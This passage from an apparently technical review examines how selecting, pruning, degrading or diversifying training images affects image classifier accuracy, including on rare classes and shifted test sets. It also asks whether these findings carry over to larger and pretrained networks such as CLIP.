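Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 selection methods under one training recipe. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, choosing the hardest images in each class by EL2N score gave 15.0% accuracy, barely better than guessing, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.5%. They computed these scores after only one epoch, but scoring at epoch 20 still left EL2N 26 to 30 points below random selection. On a four-class set of retinal scans, about 4,000 images chosen by EL2N gave 27.7% accuracy, while random subsets of that size came within a point of the nearly perfect full-data result.

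Liu and Han also found that the ImageNet images the hardest-first rules kept tended to lie further from the centre of their class. So the rules fill the training set with atypical images, but a network trained on few typical ones doesn't learn what the class looks like.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether flawed images make this worse. They kept 5,000 CIFAR-100 images, or 10%, from a training set in which a fifth of the images had noise, fog, motion blur, low resolution or a hidden patch. In a separate test, a fifth of the labels were wrong. These are the accuracies:

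| How they chose the 5,000 images | Clean pool | A fifth corrupted | A fifth mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 46.7% | 37.3% | 22.7% |
| least certain predictions (entropy) | 29.6% | 28.0% | 24.3% |
| most often forgotten | 25.8% | 22.0% | 13.3% |
| largest early error (EL2N) | 9.1% | 8.6% | 6.0% |
| their own method | 54.5% | 49.4% | 39.3% |

The hardness rules did almost as badly on clean images as on corrupted ones. Corruption lowered accuracy by about 9 points with random choice but only half a point with EL2N, so the small training set explains most of the hardness rules' poor performance. Wrong labels hurt the forgetting rule more, probably because mislabelled images look hard.

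Zhang and colleagues' own method was well above random choice in all three columns. It keeps the images whose effect on training varies most over time, and for small subsets it selects them using only the first ten epochs. But it also gives the higher-scoring images more weight during training. When they removed this weighting, accuracy with 10% of the data fell by 6.55 points, most of the method's 7.8-point lead on the clean pool. They also tuned the method separately for each subset size. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from picking better images.

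When the training set is small, choosing representative images works better than choosing hard ones, but the gains are modest. *Herding* chooses images whose average representation stays close to that of the whole class. With 10,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it beat random choice by 3.9 points. Liu and Han estimate that adding about 4,000 random images would have produced the same gain. When they counted selection time as well as training time, simple strategies such as random sampling or training briefly on all the data won all 16 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

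### What selection does to the tail

Data pruning can seriously reduce accuracy on some classes even when average accuracy is high. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) measured accuracy class by class. One popular pruning method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images whose predicted probabilities fluctuate most during training. On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-19 network, it had arguably the best average accuracy of the methods compared. But when it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely and cut most heavily from classes that were already difficult for the network.

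Their alternative gives each class a share of the images proportional to its error rate on held-out images, then picks randomly within the class. Training on half of CIFAR-100 chosen this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% with the full dataset to 45.4%, and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. They also kept the number of images per class that hardness-based methods selected, but chose the images at random. This often gave higher accuracy on the worst class than the original methods did. It seems to help to give difficult classes more images, but not to pick the difficult images within each class.

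In a simple model, two classes lie on a line, centred at −1 and +1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Training on a random sample with twice as many images of the wide class as of the narrow one moves the boundary towards the narrow class, and the error becomes 9.1% on both. If a researcher instead removes the easiest images, those near the class centres, the narrow class loses more of its images but the boundary hardly moves, because the images near the boundary determine its position and none of them have been removed.

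Mild pruning does less harm. When Sorscher and colleagues kept 80% of ImageNet, accuracy on each class barely changed, with a very small loss on the classes that were already worst. But every difficulty score they tried made class sizes more unequal, so they guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have had under equal pruning.

They also tested ResNet-50s on 17 shifted test sets with distorted or restyled images. The network trained on all of ImageNet averaged 58.2%, one trained on the hardest 70% averaged 57.8%, and one trained on the hardest half averaged 56.0%. A network trained on all the data with a different recipe averaged 55.9%, so the recipe mattered about as much as discarding the easiest half of the images. The comparison didn't include random subsets of the same sizes, so it can't show that hard images prepare a network for a shift better than random ones do.

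Accuracy by class can still hide poor results on rare kinds of images within a class. For example, a classifier trained on a pruned set with no cockpit views could still score well on airplanes. The best clue about individual images comes from Feldman and Zhang's removal experiment, in which some atypical test images depended on one similar training image. This suggests that the most useful addition for an atypical input is another image like it. Difficulty scores don't measure similarity, and hard images differ from typical ones in many ways, so most of them will be irrelevant to any particular atypical test image. This may be why Pukowski and Lu's 5,000 extra hard digits raised accuracy on hard test digits so little.

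Some methods for selecting training images deliberately remove atypical ones. For each class, *HyperCore* (2025) trains a small model that draws a boundary around the class's images, and discards those outside as probably mislabelled, ambiguous or corrupted. It outperformed other selection methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when some labels were wrong and when it kept few images. But a rare, correctly labelled image can also fall outside the boundary, so this approach could improve average accuracy while removing the only examples of some rare kinds.

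### Degrading some training images on purpose

If the atypical inputs are noisy or blurred photographs, a researcher can make suitable training images instead of searching for them. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and degraded between 0% and 100% of them. The degraded images replaced the originals, so the training set stayed the same size. They used random pixel noise, *salt-and-pepper noise* (random black and white pixels) and blur, at three strengths each, with ten runs per setting.

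Degrading a small share of the training images greatly improved accuracy on degraded test images. When salt-and-pepper noise covered 20% of the pixels in every test image, networks trained on clean images got about 25% right. Accuracy rose to about 91% when 10% to 20% of the training images were noisy. For strong blur, it rose from about 20% to over 80%. Most of the gain came from degrading 5% to 10% of the training images, and degrading more changed little.

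The loss of accuracy on clean test images depended on the type of degradation. With salt-and-pepper noise, clean accuracy fell only from about 92% to 91%, even at the highest strength. With moderate and strong blur, it fell much more as the share of blurred training images rose, and the paper reports a drop of "around 20%". This is a reason to keep the share small, especially since larger shares improved accuracy on degraded images very little.

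Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network on the kind of degradation it had trained on, so the gains may not carry over to other kinds. Adversarial training, for example, helped on noise but hurt on fog. It is also unclear whether the share or the number of degraded images matters. Ten percent is 4,500 images in a training set of 45,000 but only 300 in a set of 3,000.

### Choosing a few thousand images

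For a network trained from scratch on a few thousand images, the safest starting point is a random sample with equal numbers per class. Liu and Han recommend this when computing time is limited, and every hardness rule in the tables above does worse at that size, except that entropy does slightly better when labels are wrong. If the pool is very uneven, the numbers per class or group need separate thought, as discussed earlier.

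The best way to spend the rest of the budget depends on whether anyone knows what the atypical inputs will look like. If they are a known kind, such as seaplanes or patients under 55, images of that kind are probably the best to add. If they are ordinary photographs with known defects, degrading a tenth of the training images needs no extra labels and is easy to test. If nobody knows what they will look like, none of these studies strongly supports any particular selection rule. Collecting from more varied sources seems more promising than picking the hardest images from one source, but the evidence for this is mostly Friedman and Chowers' experiment with generated pictures.

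The advice may be different for a pretrained network. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned it on selected CIFAR-10 images. With 5,000 of them, it did as well as or better than with all 50,000. Such a network has already learned what ordinary animals and vehicles look like, so it may need fewer typical examples.

Anyone trying a rule for selecting training images should compare it with several random selections of the same size. They should also measure error on atypical test images separately, because a rule that deletes a rare kind of image can look like an improvement if only average accuracy is measured.

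## Do results from small networks hold for larger and pretrained ones?

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch. People with only a few thousand labelled images now often start from a large network pretrained on millions of other images, so it matters which findings also hold for these networks.

### Do different networks memorise the same images?

Feldman and Zhang repeated their CIFAR-100 measurements with ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100, training 2,000 networks of each design on random 70% subsets. For each design, they listed the images with a memorisation score above a threshold and, separately, the strong train-test pairs. They compared the lists from two designs by *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

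Even the two runs of a single design described earlier gave lists of strong pairs with a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.7. Compared with that figure, the lists from different designs were also very similar. The scores differed most between designs whose test accuracy differed most, as one would expect, because a more accurate network gets more left-out images right and so gives them lower memorisation scores. Rankings by consistency score also barely changed between convolutional designs on CIFAR-10.

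All four designs were convolutional, and none started from pretrained weights. Network size can also change what a network memorises. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?*, identified training images whose memorisation increases as the network grows. Distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce a larger one's outputs, reduced memorisation mostly on those images and also improved test accuracy. This seems to conflict with a simple reading of the long-tail theory, in which memorising less should lower accuracy. But a distilled network also gets extra information from the larger network, so the result and the theory can both be right.

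### Depth, width and augmentation

Hoiem and colleagues measured how network size shifts the learning curve on CIFAR-100. All the networks in this table started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and the errors come from the fitted curves:

| Network | Weights | Error, 25 images per class | Error, 400 per class | Data-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 43.5% | 18.9% | 7.3 |
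| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 35.8% | 18.3% | 4.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 33.5% | 15.0% | 5.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 68.9 million | 34.3% | 14.0% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 126.9 million | 30.8% | 13.4% | 5.8 |
| six ResNet-18s combined | 70.1 million | 36.9% | 16.0% | 7.1 |

The largest network did best with both 25 and 400 images per class, contrary to the traditional advice to use a simple model when data is scarce. None of the larger networks relied on data more than ResNet-18 did.

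This may be true only of pretrained networks. Without ImageNet pretraining, ResNet-50 had 27.7% error at 400 images per class and ResNet-18 had 27.9%. At 100 per class, ResNet-50 was slightly worse, with 46.3% against 44.9%. So the extra depth gave almost no benefit without pretraining, though a comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about depth in general.

The benefit of data augmentation also depends on whether the network is pretrained and which layers are trained. On Places365 with 400 images per class, augmentation lowered the error of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch from 63.7% to 58.0%. It lowered the error of a pretrained network from 56.7% to 53.9%, and from 60.5% to 60.0% when only the last layer was trained. Based on the fitted curves, these gains match those from training on about 2.7, 2.2 and 1.2 times as many images, respectively. The multiplier of 1.8 that Hoiem and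 colleagues give is therefore better read as a typical value than as a constant.

### What pretraining does to the curve

These are the fitted errors for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without ImageNet pretraining. The last row extends the curves beyond the data.

| Images per class | From scratch | Pretrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.0% | 43.5% | 31.5 points |
| 100 | 44.9% | 26.5% | 18.4 points |
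| 400 | 27.9% | 18.9% | 9.0 points |
| 1,600 | 18.3% | 15.4% | 2.9 points |

Over the measured range, a pretrained network performed about as well as one trained from scratch on four times as many labelled images. The two learning curves get closer as the training set grows. The fitted curves cross at about 4,200 images per class if the exponent is free and about 1.3 million if it is fixed at −0.5, so the data don't show whether pretraining eventually hurts performance.

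CIFAR-100 is probably a favourable case for pretraining, because ImageNet contains many of the same kinds of object. On Places365, whose classes are scenes, pretraining lowered the error at 400 images per class only from 57.9% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10, four optimisation methods performed about equally well from a pretrained start but differed clearly from scratch, so a learning curve measured from scratch depends more on the training recipe.

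Some people keep the pretrained network fixed and train only a new last layer, because they expect training every weight to need a lot of data. On CIFAR-100 with 400 images per class, training only the last layer gave 32.4% error, compared with 18.9% when every weight was trained. Even with 25 images per class, training every weight gave an error about 2 points lower.

### Fewer images that get worse

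Pretraining also changes which images a network gets wrong. Kaplun and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet. For each test image, they measured an accuracy profile, which gives the chance of a correct answer on that image at each level of overall accuracy. With training from scratch, many profiles fell in places, meaning that some better networks did worse on those images. Pretraining removed nearly all of these falls, and most images became "compatible", with a chance of a correct answer close to the network's overall accuracy. The profiles of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch were much closer to those of a DenseNet-121 trained from scratch than to those of a pretrained ResNet-18.

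One possible explanation is that networks trained from scratch start with poor assumptions about images, and pretraining corrects them. Kaplun and colleagues proved that a learner never gets worse on any image as its overall accuracy improves if it starts with the right assumptions and updates them by the rules of probability.

The experiment varied training time, so it doesn't show directly that accuracy falls on fewer images as the training set grows. Pretrained networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose with their CIFAR-10 accuracy. This result is weaker than it looks for the networks pretrained on ImageNet, because the CIFAR-10-Neg images originally come from ImageNet and those networks may have trained on some of them.

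### Forecasting from a few labelled X-rays

*How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* tests whether the start of a learning curve can predict the rest when the classifier uses a pretrained network. The researchers built a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of 21 findings on chest X-rays. They kept the pretrained network fixed and trained only a last layer on 5 to 1,000 positive cases, with five negative cases for each positive one. They scored the classifiers by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and fitted an extended power law to the results.

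The early slope of the fitted curve correlated strongly with the score on all the available data. In the text, this is the slope at 50 positive cases (300 images, counting the negatives), but the plot uses the slope at 5. Forecast errors fell quickly until the fit included about 50 to 100 cases and fell little after that.

The choice of pretrained network made a large difference. For an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, the fits implied that 16 of the 21 findings would need more than a million positive cases to reach an AUROC of 0.9, or would never reach it. For XraySigLIP, a transformer trained on a million X-rays and their accompanying text, 13 of 20 findings needed fewer than 100 positive cases.

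Individual forecasts are much less reliable than the overall correlation. For atelectasis, a common finding in which part of the lung collapses, the fit for XraySigLIP predicted an AUROC of 0.9 with 67 cases, but the classifier reached only 0.81 with all the available data. The fitting procedure also forced every curve to level off between 0.8 and 1, although many classifiers ended far below 0.8. Anyone using the method should check its forecasts against a few larger training sets.

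### Why web images helped on shifted test sets

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, was trained to match 400 million web images with their captions. It was far more accurate on sketches, cartoons and other shifted images than ImageNet-trained networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images, so it had high effective robustness. This seemed to contradict the experiments in which adding training images moved a network along the line but not above it.

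CLIP differed from earlier networks in its use of captions, its training method, and the number and kinds of images it was trained on. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) separated some of these differences by adding captions to ImageNet photographs. On the same images, networks trained with captions were no more robust than networks trained with ordinary labels. The paper attributes CLIP's robustness to its more diverse training images.

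Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained ResNet-50s with ordinary labels on images from different sources. They tested them on 100 ImageNet classes and on four shifted versions of those classes:

| Training images | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Average shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | ImageNet, 100 classes | 87.0% | 42.4% |
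| about 480,000 | the same plus web images | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| about 1.2 million | ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| about 1.2 million | mixed sources, 100 classes | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| about 2.4 million | mixed sources, 100 classes | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| about 12 million | larger ImageNet | 93.9% | 53.8% |

Training on the 2.4 million mixed images gave about the same robustness as CLIP's ResNet-50 got from 400 million. Training on 12 million images from the ImageNet family gave worse results on the shifted sets than training on 480,000 from more varied sources. But the mixed images all came from searches for the 100 test classes, while the larger ImageNet collections included many other classes, so some of the advantage could come from having more images of the test classes. Feuer and colleagues also reported each network's best shifted score during training, which slightly inflates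 all the scores.

A small vision transformer was less accurate than the ResNet-50 on the shifted sets in every row except the last, where it was half a point more accurate. The gap was 17 points with 120,000 images. Rankings of network designs from web-scale training therefore don't hold for small training sets.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) ran the cleanest test of training-set composition. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or unclear, and trained classifiers to sort a collection of 200 million. They kept only the images classified with confidence, which were 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP networks from scratch on equal numbers of images, and removed misplaced images from the test sets.

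The network trained on 57 million photographs got 17.8% of the renditions right, while one trained on 57 million random web images got 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions to 40.8% and barely changed accuracy on photographs. At every training set size from 4 million to 57 million images, networks trained only on photographs had roughly 0.4 times the accuracy of networks trained on random web images on most rendition test sets. Adding photographs improved accuracy on renditions, but by much less per image than adding renditions. On shifted test sets made of photographs, the photograph-only network was as robust as the others.

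So the composition of CLIP's training data explains most of its advantage on renditions. The web collection contained images like the test images, and a larger one without them would not have closed the gap. The experiment with generated CIFAR-like pictures gave the same result at a thousandth of the scale.

Diverse training images still help a little with kinds of image that are missing from training. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tests whether a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, plus sketches of cats, can recognise sketches of dogs. Varied training images improved accuracy on these missing combinations, but networks that had trained on similar images were still more accurate. Adding another source of training images does not always make a network more robust. In *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), networks trained on a mix of sources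 had robustness between that of networks trained on each source alone.

### More images or more passes?

A different question for pretraining without labels is whether a larger pool of images is always better. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers to give matching outputs for differently altered views of the same image. They fixed the total number of image presentations and varied the number of different images. They tested the frozen network by classifying new images according to their nearest labelled neighbours.

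For satellite photographs, training on a random 1.5% of the pool gave better results than training on all of it. After 200 million image presentations, nearest-neighbour accuracy averaged 92.2% for the network trained on about 770,000 images and 89.1% for the one trained on all 51 million. Each image was presented about 260 times in the small set and about 4 times in the full pool. Too little training doesn't seem to explain the result, because the full-pool network got 1.6 points worse between 50 million and 400 million presentations. With a trained linear classifier instead of nearest neighbours, the small set's lead at 200 million presentations shrank from 3.1 points to 0.76. The small set also gave better results with a smaller and a larger transformer.

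ImageNet gave the opposite result. Halving its pool lowered accuracy by 4.65 points at 100 million presentations. One likely reason is that satellite images show the same places repeatedly, while ImageNet photographs are more varied.

Barseghyan and colleagues trained each network only once and didn't retune the settings for each pool size, which can distort a learning curve. A random 1.5% of the pool must leave out most of the rarest kinds of scene, and because they averaged accuracy over whole tasks, their results can't show whether accuracy on those scenes fell.

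*Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) reports that pretraining loss on satellite images follows a power law between 5,000 and 1 million training images. Because this result is about pretraining loss and is based on three training set sizes, it doesn't contradict the finding that a smaller pool of images can produce a more useful network.

### Which conclusions carry over

Adding images from a region missing from the training set helps far more than adding images from a region already covered. This is the safest conclusion to carry over to larger and pretrained networks, since it holds for CIFAR-sized networks and for CLIP networks trained on tens of millions of images. The same images also seem to be atypical for different convolutional networks of similar accuracy trained on the same data, so scoring images with a small network is a reasonable way to find them.

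The numerical results don't transfer. Pretraining can change a learning curve's exponent, the error level, the number of images needed for a target accuracy and the ranking of network designs. A list of images on which accuracy falls as training improves is specific to training from scratch. Advice to prefer a small network when images are scarce doesn't apply to pretrained networks.

No published study seems to have measured consistency profiles for pretrained networks across training set sizes, so it is unknown whether pretraining shortens the flat start of the curve for atypical images or only lowers the curve for typical ones. The long-tail theory is also largely untested for pretrained networks. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, memorisation nearly vanished, but the fixed layers had already trained on every image in the dataset. With the last layer trained on 70%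 of the images, their networks scored 75.8%, compared with 72.3% for full networks trained on the same subsets. A network pretrained on other images would not have this advantage, and might still need its own example of each rare kind.
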